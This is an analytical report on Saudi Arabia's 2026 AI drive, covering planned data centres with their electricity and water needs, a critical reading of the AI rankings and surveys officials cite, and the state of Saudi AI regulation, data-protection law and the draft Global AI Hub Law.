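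The partnership with AWS seems to have shrunk, at least in the near term. In November 2025 AWS planned to install up to 150,000 GPUs in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, which would need about 350 MW. By September 2026 the companies were promising up to 50 MW by 2028, according to MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). That is enough power for about 21,000 Blackwell GPUs. AWS may still intend to install the rest after 2028. The ordinary AWS cloud region, a separate project dating from March 2024, was due to open in December 2026.

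#### New sites

MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea. This 100 MW is part of a 360 MW first phase and should be ready in 2028 (Gad, 2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a preliminary agreement under which the AI cloud company Nebius could take up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW.

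A much larger campus, of 6 GW, is less advanced. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that Humain had chosen a contractor on an "early contractor involvement basis", meaning the builder helps with design and costs before the client settles the final contract. Humain also announced a 250 MW data centre with the American cloud company Together AI, according to Gad's *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom* (2026). Another company, Al Moammar Information Systems, plans to expand its data centres to a total of 192 MW, according to MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026).

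The table gives the latest stage that public information supports for each project.

| Project | Planned capacity | Latest confirmed stage | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheen III | – | In use | – |
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | 35.1 MW | In use (1.1 MW) | 2027 |
| Humain and AMD | 500 MW | In use (size unpublished) | About 2030 |
| Humain and Qualcomm | 200 MW | Chips in place (number unpublished), Adobe moving work to them | – |
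| AWS cloud region | – | Near opening | December 2026 |
| Humain at Riyadh and Dammam | 200 MW | Under construction | Early 2026 |
| Hexagon | 480 MW | Under construction | December 2029 |
| Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon | 100 MW | Under construction | 2028 |
| Humain's 6 GW campus | 6 GW | Announced, contractor chosen | – |
| Nvidia chips for a US customer | 50 MW | Announced | June 2027 |
| AWS and Humain's AI Zone | 50 MW | Announced | 2028 |
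| Humain and xAI | More than 500 MW | Announced | – |
| Humain and Together AI | 250 MW | Announced | – |
| Project Halo, with Luma AI | 2 GW | Announced | – |
| Al Moammar's expansion | 192 MW in total | Announced | – |

Adding up the capacities in the table could count some of them twice, because the agreement with AMD is for chips and the one with DataVolt is for a building that could house them. The US government's approval also limits the whole list, since it covers purchases by Humain of up to 35,000 chips, while the Nvidia plans alone involve hundreds of thousands.

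### Electricity

Saudi officials present power as the country's main advantage. MCIT's brochure offers investors about 12.8 GW of "available power capacity" across the grid, with prices fixed for 15 years. The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, has called Saudi power the most efficient, reliable and sustainable "on planet Earth" (Halabi and Itayim, 2025, *Saudi’s new energy moment*).

Data centres use little of that power today. Official statistics do not list their consumption separately, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but Alshehri and colleagues estimate it at 2.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 0.85% of the national total. That implies a national total of about 330 TWh, or an average of 37.5 GW. Data centres drawing 12.8 GW all year would use about a third as much electricity as the whole country did in 2024. At the 3 GW goal, they would use about 8% as much.

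Whether the 12.8 GW is spare depends on what "available" means. MCIT could be counting power stations that have electricity to sell, or only places on the grid where a large customer could connect. Al-Kinani reports that the country may need 2.5 to 5 GW of additional generation by 2030 to support data centres, which would be odd if 12.8 GW of generation were idle. Capacity that is spare in winter may also be fully used in summer, when air conditioning pushes Saudi demand to its peak and data centres need the most cooling.

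Connections also take time. The brochure promises temporary power for construction within six months and a full grid connection in less than 27 to 30 months, although another page advertises a "time to market" of 10 to 24 months. A developer that needs 30 months would have to start by mid-2028 to count towards the 2030 goal. That leaves less than two years for most of the announced projects to move forward.

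#### How much cheap power is worth

Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, has told the AI industry that Saudi Arabia will offer "the lowest-cost energy to build data centres anywhere in the world", according to Middle East Eye. Low energy prices help, but Alshehri and colleagues found that a project's costs depend more on how efficient the computers are and how fully their owner uses them.

Saudi Arabia's advantage may lie more in having land and power ready quickly than in the price of electricity, provided that the power connections arrive on time. A GPU that needs 2.33 kW uses about 20,400 kilowatt-hours in a year, so each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour saves about $200. MCIT's figures of $130 billion and 3 GW imply a capital cost of about $100,000 for each GPU and its share of the building, or $20,000 a year over five years. Electricity that was five cents cheaper would save customers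 about $1,000 a year on each GPU, but leaving the GPU idle for a few weeks could cancel that saving.

Alshehri and colleagues expect Saudi data centres to emit 6 to 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, up from 1.6 million in 2024, if the country still relies mainly on fossil fuels. Even the highest figure is about 4% of current national emissions. They estimate that meeting the national target of 50% renewable electricity could cut data-centre emissions by about 68%. Saudi Arabia is also investing in shale gas, which could power data centres at night when solar panels cannot.

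#### Cooling and water

AI servers produce so much heat in a small space that fans often cannot remove it, so operators pipe liquid close to the chips. This liquid circulates in a closed loop and uses little water. How the building then gets rid of the heat matters more. Evaporating water takes less electricity, while dry coolers save water but use more power and work less well in hot weather. Riyadh is hot and short of water, so developers there have to choose between using more water and using more electricity.

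MCIT's brochure gives the country's treated-water capacity as more than 6 to 7 million cubic metres a day and promises approval of connection requests in 11 weeks. A common rule of thumb for evaporative cooling is 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 3 GW of data centres would need about 130,000 cubic metres a day, or 2% of that capacity. The national supply could cover that, but a single 1 GW campus would still need more than 40,000 cubic metres delivered to one place every day. Alshehri and colleagues cite Microsoft's waterless cooling as an alternative, and Saudi developers could adopt similar designs if they accepted the higher electricity use.

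## Rankings, model tests and surveys

Saudi Arabia came 14th in the 2024 edition of the Global AI Index, largely because of money that the government had announced but not yet assigned to projects. The March release gives the same rank for 2025. Most of the other rankings that officials cited during the year come from single charts in Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, and officials often give them names that overstate what the charts measure. For example, the claim that the country ranks second for public awareness seems to come from an opinion survey from late 2021. Surveys also suggest that AI use is common among Saudi employees and students, but most of this evidence predates the Year of AI designation.

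### How weights change a ranking

The publisher of a composite index chooses indicators, such as the number of AI researchers or the amount of investment. These have different units, so the publisher converts each indicator to a shared scale, often with 0 for the lowest country and 100 for the highest. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Two publishers can produce different rankings from similar data, so Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares the main AI indexes on these choices.

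Here is an invented example with three countries and two indicators:

| Country | Talent | Investment | Total with equal weights | Total with talent at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 65.0 (1st) | 60.0 (3rd) |
| B | 70 | 55 | 62.5 (2nd) | 64.0 (1st) |
| C | 55 | 68 | 61.5 (3rd) | 60.2 (2nd) |

Country A drops from first to last although nothing about it has changed. Neither set of weights is wrong. A reader who wants to know where researchers are would prefer the second set, while someone interested in where the money is going might choose weights that favour A even more than the first set does.

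An extreme value on one indicator can also give a country a large advantage in the total, even if it does poorly on the others. If one country announces ten times as much investment as the next, it scores 100 on that indicator and every other country scores about 10 or less.

### The Global AI Index

Tortoise Media, a British news company, publishes the Global AI Index. The index combines indicators of "scale", a country's total AI capacity, and "intensity", its capacity relative to its population and economy (Security Informed, 2024). In the 2024 edition, Saudi Arabia ranked 10th for scale but 24th for intensity, according to EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world*.

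That edition covered 83 countries and used 122 indicators, which Tortoise grouped into three pillars and seven sub-pillars. Eye of Riyadh lists the Saudi ranks:

| Pillar | Sub-pillar | Saudi rank, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Government strategy | 1 |
| Investment | Commercial ecosystem | 7 |
| Innovation | Development | 26 |
| Innovation | Research | 42 |
| Implementation | Infrastructure | 29 |
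| Implementation | Operating environment | 41 |
| Implementation | Talent | 60 |

These seven ranks average about 29, yet Saudi Arabia places 14th overall. Averaging ranks is crude because it ignores how far apart the countries are, but the gap suggests that the high overall place is mostly due to the two investment results.

In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024), Joe White, a data analyst at Tortoise who worked on the index, attributed the Kingdom's rise from 31st to 14th mainly to a $40 billion investment that the government "said it would put into AI", far more than any other country. His colleague Serena Cesareo said it was still unclear where the government wanted to direct the money. Because the index counts announcements, the promise itself was enough to raise the Kingdom's rank. White also warned that a narrow focus on state projects could hold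 back the rest of the industry.

Saudi Arabia's rank for talent, 60th out of 83, may have been slightly too low. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024) accepts that talent is one of the Kingdom's biggest challenges but argues that some of the index's data understate recent progress. For example, SAMAI had only just started when Tortoise published the ranking, though a short online course would do little to change the Kingdom's position.

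#### The 2025 edition

The March release may be right about 2025, or it may have misdated the 2024 result. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* lists Switzerland 12th and the Netherlands 13th in the newer edition, so Saudi Arabia could have been 14th. Keeping that rank would have been a respectable result, because the index had grown to 93 countries. But the newer edition also used fewer indicators, 108 from 23 sources according to African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index*, so the two editions do not measure quite the same thing.

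African Manager's report also shows that countries far apart in rank can have similar scores lower in the table. Egypt was 47th and Tunisia 85th, but at most eight points separated them, because Tunisia scored 7 out of 100 and no African country scored more than 15. The report also gives Tunisia between 44 and 90 "out of 100" in every sub-category, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 7. Those numbers are probably ranks mislabelled as scores, in which case research is Tunisia's strongest area rather than its weakest.

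In December 2025 Okaz reported that Saudi Arabia also ranked fifth in the world, and first among Arab countries, for growth of the AI sector in the index. The report credits several of SDAIA's programmes but does not explain how Tortoise measured growth or over what period. Growth rankings usually favour countries that start small. A country that goes from 10 AI companies to 20 has grown by 100%, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500 has grown by only 50% despite adding far more companies. Saudi Arabia can therefore rank fifth for growth and 14th overall. *Saudi Arabia's AI maturity is rising* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, repeats the growth result but cites Arab News for it, so it is not independent confirmation.

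MCIT still listed Saudi Arabia as 14th in the Global AI Index in a statement that also covered Stanford HAI's 2026 results. This suggests the ministry had no newer rank to cite. Any edition Tortoise compiled before the spring of 2026 would not reflect any effects of the Year of AI.

### Rankings from Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* is a long collection of charts from many data providers. Stanford also has a composite ranking, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, but most of the "first" and "third" places that Saudi officials cite come from individual charts in the report. There are so many charts that most countries do well in a few. Okaz lists seven results from the 2026 report and presents them as an achievement of the Year of AI.

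#### First for women in AI

The claim that Saudi Arabia ranks first for "empowering women" predates the designation of 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence. Saudi Gazette reported it in April 2025, citing that year's Stanford report and a female-to-male ratio. In June 2026 Okaz reported it as a result "for 2026".

The 2026 version uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent from research papers, data repositories and new models. According to Stanford HAI, women made up 32.3% of Saudi Arabia's AI authors and inventors in 2025, ahead of Australia, Canada and Italy at about 30% each. The "first globally" ranking covers only the 21 countries in the chart, which leaves out China.

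This lead is real but narrow. Zeki counted about 3,430 AI authors and inventors in Saudi Arabia, so roughly 1,100 were women. If about 70 of them had been recorded as men, Australia would have come first. Stanford HAI also notes that no country is close to parity and that the ratio has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010.

Women's share of authors is not enough to establish "empowerment", since the chart does not show whether women in Saudi AI lead teams, win funding or earn as much as men. Okaz credits SDAIA's training for the ranking, but a woman who finished SAMAI's introductory course would appear in Zeki's data only if she had also published research or built a model. Universities such as KAUST are more likely to deserve the credit.

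#### First for security, privacy and cryptography

MCIT puts Saudi Arabia first in the world in "AI security, privacy, and encryption". The ranking compares the share of each country's AI authors and inventors who specialise in this field, not how safe its systems are. According to Arab News' *Report ranks Saudi Arabia No. 1 in the world for security* (2026), the share is 15% in Saudi Arabia, 13% in India and 12% in the Emirates.

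India has far more AI security researchers than Saudi Arabia. Zeki counted about 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, and 13% of them is roughly 6,600 people, compared with about 500 in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi share suggests a national strength in the subject, but it doesn't measure how well the country's systems are protected.

#### Second for public awareness

Okaz's June report also claims second place in the world for public awareness of AI, without naming a source. The same wording appeared three years earlier in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 2nd in global study of AI awareness* (2023), which cites Stanford's report for that year. The data behind it came from the polling company Ipsos, which interviewed 19,504 adults aged 16 to 74 in 28 countries in late 2021, or about 700 per country on average. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives the results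 for each statement:

| Statement | Saudis who agreed | Rank among 28 countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 76% | 2nd, after China |
| I know which types of products and services use AI | 69% | Joint 2nd, with India |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 73% | 6th |

Arab News describes the most important question as one about "society's knowledge of the benefits and value" of AI products, which corresponds to the first statement. But whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks is a matter of opinion, and people could agree or disagree however much they know about AI. The second statement is closer to awareness and gives the official claim some support. The Kingdom ranked sixth on the third statement, which is the most direct. All three results depend on people's own view of what they know, because Ipsos did not test their knowledge.

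The survey took place about a year before ChatGPT came out and almost three years before SAMAI began, so neither SAMAI nor the Year of AI can have produced the result. In November 2025 Saudi Gazette reported a newer, lower ranking, which placed the Kingdom eighth in the world for public awareness. Seven months later SDAIA cited second place again. It seems to have reused the old result, unless it has a newer survey that it has not named. Ipsos's 2025 survey is an unlikely source, since Saudi Arabia does not appear in Stanford HAI's comparison of excitement and nervousness by country from that survey.

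#### Growth in talent

News reports on the same Stanford data disagree about which country had the fastest growth in its share of AI talent between 2019 and 2025. Arab News and Okaz say it was Saudi Arabia, at more than 100%, while Middle East AI News says it was the United Arab Emirates, at 121%. The two claims conflict if they refer to the same measure, but the sources agree that both countries more than doubled their share.

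More AI professionals moved to Saudi Arabia than left in 2025, and it ranked fourth for their net migration, behind Luxembourg, the Emirates and Australia. Its 60th place for talent in the Global AI Index fits poorly with these results, but both could be true, since a country can attract people quickly and still have few of them. Zeki's count works out at about 10 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Saudi Arabia, compared with 28 in the Emirates and 110 in Switzerland.

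### The claim to lead in AI models

The March release claims "a leading position" for Saudi Arabia in model development in the Arab world. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions* (2026) strengthened this to "leading the Arab world". MCIT says the Kingdom is third in the world for developing advanced models. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 3rd globally in leading AI models, job growth rate* attributes the third place to Stanford's index and gives ALLaM as an example of Saudi work.

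Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. The list leaves out many useful models, including some that are very good at a single language.

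In 2025 the United States had 50 notable models, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong one each. The chart covers only selected places, so Saudi Arabia may have had some despite being absent, but it would have needed at least five to share third place. No Saudi organisation appears on Stanford HAI's list of the twenty organisations with the most notable models. The last five on that list had one model each, so no Saudi organisation can have had more than one. MCIT's third-place ranking for the Kingdom probably comes from an earlier edition. Outside the United States and China, the numbers are so small that two models in 2025 would have put a country ahead of Britain, Canada and France.

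The most relevant ranking for comparing Arab countries is the development sub-pillar of the Global AI Index, which covers innovation, AI solutions and new products. Middle East AI News reports that in 2024 the Emirates ranked 9th for development and 12th for research, while Saudi Arabia ranked 26th and 42nd. These rankings are two years old and cover more than models, but they come from the same index that SDAIA cites for the Kingdom's overall rank. Saudi Arabia is probably first or second in the region, so "a leading position" is a fair description, but the evidence does not support putting it first.

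#### ALLaM and its rivals

ALLaM, Humain's Arabic model, began at SDAIA. PwC describes a service for government bodies that combines ALLaM with IBM's AI platform on a Saudi cloud. ALLaM's two best-known regional competitors come from Abu Dhabi. G42 and its partners developed Jais, and the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute developed Falcon.

To find out which model is best, a tester would put the same Arabic questions to the latest version of each under the same conditions. The test should also include current American and Chinese models, since a Saudi ministry or bank could choose one of those. Ideally the tester would be independent and would keep the questions private, because a model can score well on published questions just because they were in its training data. The March release includes no scores. Results from ALLaM's early versions in 2024 would not help much, given how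 much its competitors have changed since.

HELM Arabic, a set of tests from Stanford researchers, is closer to what is needed. Stanford HAI reports that an Arabic model from the region outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on it. This is encouraging for Humain's basic idea, since it suggests that a regional developer can beat much larger companies in Arabic. But Stanford HAI's summary does not name the winning model. The result would be the best evidence yet for the Saudi claim if the winner was ALLaM, but would count against that claim if the winner was Emirati. Both American models are also now out of date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, cheap model even when new.

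Arabic models should be tested separately on dialects. Most Arabic documents are in Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak regional dialects that differ greatly from it and from one another. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect. Arabic models could have a similar weakness, so a model that writes excellent official letters may still misunderstand a caller from Jeddah. For a public service, understanding callers could be the more valuable skill.

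### Surveys of companies, workers and the public

#### PwC's survey of executives

In a PwC survey, 60% of Saudi respondents reported large or very large improvements in employee productivity from AI, compared with 46% globally. The respondents were directors or more senior staff at organisations with revenues above $100 million, so the result does not cover small businesses. They were also judging their own organisations, and many had presumably approved the AI spending themselves.

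PwC surveyed 1,217 people worldwide and reports a Saudi sample of only 35. That number is doubtful because it doesn't match the published percentages. PwC reports several Saudi answers as 2%, but one person out of 35 is 2.9%. It also reports that 78% of companies in the Saudi sample have an AI vision that matches their business goals, but no whole number of people out of 35 rounds to 78%. The published percentages fit a sample of 45. PwC may have weighted the answers or printed the wrong sample size.

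Saudi companies may well be getting more from AI than companies elsewhere, but this survey is weak evidence for it, whether the sample was 45 people or 35. With 45 people, the gap between the Saudi figure of 60% and the global figure of 46% is about six respondents. Even a random sample of that size would usually have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which puts the global figure at the edge of the range. With 35 people, the margin would be 16 points.

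Other answers were less positive. The Saudi respondents estimated a 30% return on AI spending, against a global average of 37%, and fewer of them said that AI had helped their organisations develop new products. PwC attributes this to operational gains coming before financial ones. That is plausible, but people may also overrate productivity more easily than a return they have to put a number on. PwC sells advice on AI, and its report ends with six recommendations for Saudi executives. A finding that companies have started well but need to do more suits its business, so independent confirmation would be useful.

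#### Workers, students and the public

*Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, describes a much larger survey that the University of Melbourne led with the firm. Stanford HAI gives the sample as 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in Saudi Arabia said they intentionally used AI at work on a "semiregular or regular basis", compared with 58% globally. Okaz reported this as regular use, which makes it sound more frequent.

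The survey was online, and Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment would not fully correct the bias if people who answer online surveys like technology more than others of the same age and education. AI use at work is probably high in Saudi Arabia, but the true share could be well below 80%.

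The same survey found that 84% of Saudis accept or approve of AI and 89% expect benefits from it, while 62% are willing to trust it, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia leads in AI optimism, investment, and adoption*. This suggests that a fair number of people welcome the technology without fully trusting it. Similarly, in Ipsos' earlier *Spotlight KSA* (2023), 75% of Saudis saw more benefits than drawbacks, almost the same as in 2021, but the share who said AI products made them nervous had risen by 15 points to 66%.

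Students report even higher use than employees. Arab News, again citing Stanford HAI, puts the share of Saudi university students who use generative AI at 89%, compared with 67% in the United States and Britain. Okaz ranks Saudi Arabia third on this measure, and Middle East AI News ranks it second, behind Indonesia.

The best source on businesses is still GASTAT's survey, which covers ordinary firms as well as large ones. A newer survey covers only finance. *Saudi banks accelerate AI adoption as cyber risks mount* (Narayanan, November 2026) reports that 67% of Saudi financial institutions expect to deploy AI at full scale within a year. So far they use it mainly in support functions.

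| Group | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| University students | 89% | Use of generative AI |
| Employees | More than 80% | Semiregular or regular use at work |
| Financial institutions | 67% | Expectation of full-scale deployment within 12 months |
| Businesses | 33.1% | Use of AI in 2025 |

The employee and business figures count different things, so they need not agree. A large bank and a small grocery each count as one business, though the bank may have thousands of employees. Staff may also use chatbots on their own phones at companies that have never adopted AI. The online sample could also explain some of the gap. GASTAT's figure, which is less than half as high, is the safer one to quote for how far AI has spread through the Saudi economy.

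### Agreement, conflict and timing

The rankings agree most about the Saudi government, which they place high. The Global AI Index put Saudi Arabia first for government strategy in 2024. In a 2025 index of 195 governments, Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked it first in the Middle East and North Africa for government readiness (Zawya). Both rankings reward plans and institutions, and Saudi Arabia has many of both. The surveys consistently show that Saudis are unusually optimistic about AI. Results for research and skilled people are much less consistent, with Saudi Arabia ranking high for growth but low for current totals.

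None of these results can show an effect of the designation. Stanford HAI published its 2026 report in April, about a month after the Cabinet's decision, and its Saudi results describe 2025 or earlier. Okaz nevertheless calls them an achievement of the Year of AI. The Melbourne survey came out in 2025, as did the latest Global AI Index with a known date. PwC published its study in 2026, but its methodology doesn't include fieldwork dates. Only the survey of financial institutions clearly appeared late enough to reflect the designation, but its questions were about the future, and it has no earlier Saudi figure for comparison.

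GASTAT's next survey of businesses will be more useful, provided it repeats the 2025 question. A rise in AI adoption alone would not show that the Year of AI had an effect, because adoption was already growing and is rising in many other countries. Clearly faster growth, especially among small firms that SDAIA or CST had given training or guidance, would be stronger evidence.

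## Law, data protection and civil liberties

Saudi Arabia has no general AI law and does not appear to have adopted one in 2026. SDAIA drafted a national policy that would ban the most dangerous AI systems, but it was still unfinished in September. The binding rules on AI come mainly from laws on personal data, cybersecurity and online content. SDAIA enforces the data-protection law while also promoting AI and running some of the state's largest data systems. Rights organisations have documented long prison sentences for social-media posts, but the best-known cases have no publicly established link to AI.

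### Binding rules and advice

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide from an international law firm, describes Saudi AI regulation as a mixture of general laws, sector rules and non-binding guidance. The table also covers criminal law and the main documents from 2026.

| Rule or document | Responsible body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | SDAIA | Binding |
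| Government data policies | National Data Management Office, part of SDAIA | Binding on public bodies |
| Essential Cybersecurity Controls | National Cybersecurity Authority | Binding on the bodies it regulates |
| Cloud and telecommunications rules | CST | Binding on providers |
| Rules for finance, health care and aviation | Sector regulators | Binding within each sector |
| Anti-Cyber Crime Law | Prosecutors and courts | Binding |
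| AI Ethics Principles | SDAIA | Advice |
| Guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes | SDAIA | Advice |
| AI risk management framework | SDAIA | Advice |
| Responsible AI Policy | SDAIA | Draft |
| "AI First" policy for public bodies | SDAIA | Draft |
| Global AI Hub Law | CST | Draft |

SDAIA's generative-AI guide for government prohibits the use of restricted data and asks for human review of all outputs, but it has no penalties of its own. Breaching it can still have legal consequences when a binding rule covers the same conduct. For example, a civil servant who pastes confidential case files into a public chatbot could face discipline under the government's data rules, which apply whatever software is involved.

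SDAIA began work on its ethics principles in 2021 and issued them in 2022, its spokesperson, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told Al-Eqtisadiah. The final version followed in September 2023, according to Lexology's legal guide *Artificial Intelligence Law*. The seven principles cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability, transparency and accountability. A company that ignores them breaks the law only if it also violates a binding rule, such as the one on consent for using personal data.

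SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, Abdulrahman Al-Habib, says Saudi Arabia has more than 12 tools for regulating AI and encouraging responsible use, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The number is a poor measure of how strictly the country regulates AI, since most of the documents that CMS lists are voluntary. They include a framework for university degrees and a set of job descriptions.

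### The data-protection law

The Personal Data Protection Law covers organisations that handle information about people in the Kingdom, including organisations based abroad. A royal decree created it in 2021, the government amended it in March 2023, and organisations had until September 2024 to comply. (CMS dates the decree itself to 2024.)

An organisation needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as consent, a contract or, if the data is not sensitive, a legitimate interest. It must explain why it wants the data and collect no more than it needs. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with some exceptions. The organisation must report a harmful leak to SDAIA within 72 hours and meet further conditions before sending data abroad.

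AI developers will probably find the limits on using personal data for new purposes and the right to deletion the hardest rules to follow. A bank that records customers' calls to settle disputes would need a legal basis for training a voice assistant on them, because that is a new use. If a customer then asked the bank to delete a recording, the bank could easily delete the file but might have to retrain the model to remove the recording's influence.

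Public bodies must follow the law too, but they have wide exceptions. They can use personal data without consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. They can also collect it from third parties or reuse it for a new purpose if this is in the public interest. Police in any country need some such exceptions, but the law does not require a judge to approve their use in advance, so the protection depends heavily on how officials interpret "security" and "public interest".

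The penalties also differ between the private and public sectors. SDAIA can warn a private company or fine it up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and double the fine for a repeat offence. A person who discloses sensitive data to cause harm or for personal gain can go to prison for up to two years. A government employee who breaks the other rules mainly faces discipline by their own organisation. Anyone harmed by a violation can seek compensation in court.

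### Drafts and guidance from 2026

The closest thing to a general AI law is the draft Responsible AI Policy, which SDAIA opened for comment on 3 April 2026, three and a half weeks after the designation. It would cover public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals that develop, use or publish AI applications in the Kingdom. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) reports that the draft would put SDAIA in charge of oversight, sort AI systems into four risk levels and ban those at the highest, "critical".

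Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), by a policy consultancy, lists the main mechanisms:

- registration for certain AI systems
- labels that show how well a system complies with the ethics rules
- audits of high-risk systems
- a "sandbox", where developers can test and certify systems under supervision

Developers would also have to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). This is feasible for images and video, where software can hide a pattern in the pixels. It is much harder for text, because a short answer has little room for a pattern and a user can remove it by rewording the answer. If SDAIA keeps the rule for all outputs, many chatbots could have trouble complying.

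The consultation on the Responsible AI Policy closed on 3 May. OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), a database entry from 8 September, classifies the policy as binding but still "proposed or under development". The entry also reports early results, including greater awareness of AI governance. A draft could raise awareness, but its rules can't have been enforced yet. CMS says that nobody has published a draft or timetable for an AI-specific law. That could be correct if CMS does not count a policy as a law, but its guide does not mention the policy.

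SDAIA has finished a national framework for managing AI risks. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the framework's publication to April 2026, but Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports that it launched in July. SDAIA may have published the framework in April and promoted it later.

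Under the framework, an organisation describes its AI system, identifies the risks, scores them, decides how to treat them and then monitors the system. The score multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Chance of harm in a year | Impact | Calculation | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Catastrophic | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| 50% or more | Low | 4 × 1 = 4 | Medium |
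| 10–50% | Catastrophic | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| 50% or more | Catastrophic | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

The scale is easy to use but can understate rare disasters. "Catastrophic" impact includes threats to public safety and the loss of basic rights, yet a 0.9% yearly chance of such harm gets the same score as a near-certain minor problem. A 40% chance counts only as "high". The framework's levels also do not match the four in the draft policy ("critical", "high", "limited" and "low"), so a company could not tell from its score alone whether the policy would ban its system.

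SDAIA's example is a government agency that uses a language model to draft internal reports. Staff review every output and use only non-sensitive information, but the agency still identifies eight risks, all rated medium. The exercise could be useful if it makes officials think about possible mistakes before they start, but it could also become mere paperwork, especially if every routine project gets the same score.

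### AI offices in government bodies

Some of the work of applying these documents falls to AI offices inside public bodies. OECD's *Government AI Offices* (2026), an entry from 28 August, describes them as active since 2024, so the designation did not create them. Each office has four areas of work:

1. Strategy: set goals and performance measures for AI.
2. Governance: check compliance with SDAIA's policies and control risks.
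3. Enablement: make sure the organisation has the data, staff and computers it needs.
4. Outcomes: oversee projects and measure their results.

The offices coordinate AI projects but are not responsible for technical development. They report to SDAIA and take part in its readiness assessments, which gives SDAIA a channel into other public bodies that the Year of AI guidelines do not provide.

The OECD entry does not give the number of offices, their budgets or any examples of projects they have stopped. An office could struggle to act as a check on its own organisation, since the same staff are supposed to expand the use of AI and control its risks. Evidence that offices sometimes reject or delay unsafe projects would be more informative than the number of offices.

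### The draft Global AI Hub Law

The draft Global AI Hub Law would regulate data hosting rather than AI systems. CST published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi Arabia under foreign law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) calls these arrangements "data embassies".

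The draft Global AI Hub Law sets out three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A company would run an extended hub with the agreement of the governments involved. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved.

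#### How a data embassy works

Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia depends heavily on digital records and worried that an attack could destroy the computers holding them, so it keeps copies of important databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia controls the copies, and Luxembourg's officials need Estonian permission to enter the protected space.

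If Estonia made a similar agreement with Saudi Arabia under the draft law, it could put copies of its records in a private hub in Riyadh. Estonian law would apply to the records, and Saudi investigators would have to ask Estonia for them. But Saudi Arabia would still control the land, the electricity supply and the roads to the building. Estonia would have to trust the Saudi government to respect the agreement during a dispute, when the protection would matter most.

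That trust is easier between Estonia and Luxembourg, which both belong to the European Union and accept the authority of its courts. A country without such ties to Saudi Arabia would probably want strong encryption, with the keys kept at home, so that anyone who seized the computers could not read the data. This works well for stored backups but is less useful for AI, because computers normally have to decrypt data to process it.

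#### Where the draft stands

CMS reports that the draft is not in force. *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, a June 2026 blog post from Across Africa News, describes it as still under review, and there is no sign that the Cabinet has approved it since.

Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted AI chips, since foreign operators would keep legal control of their systems. Despite the law's delay, the United States approved sales of American chips to Humain that November, with its own security conditions. The law could still attract foreign customers who do not want Saudi courts to have authority over their data.

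### International memberships

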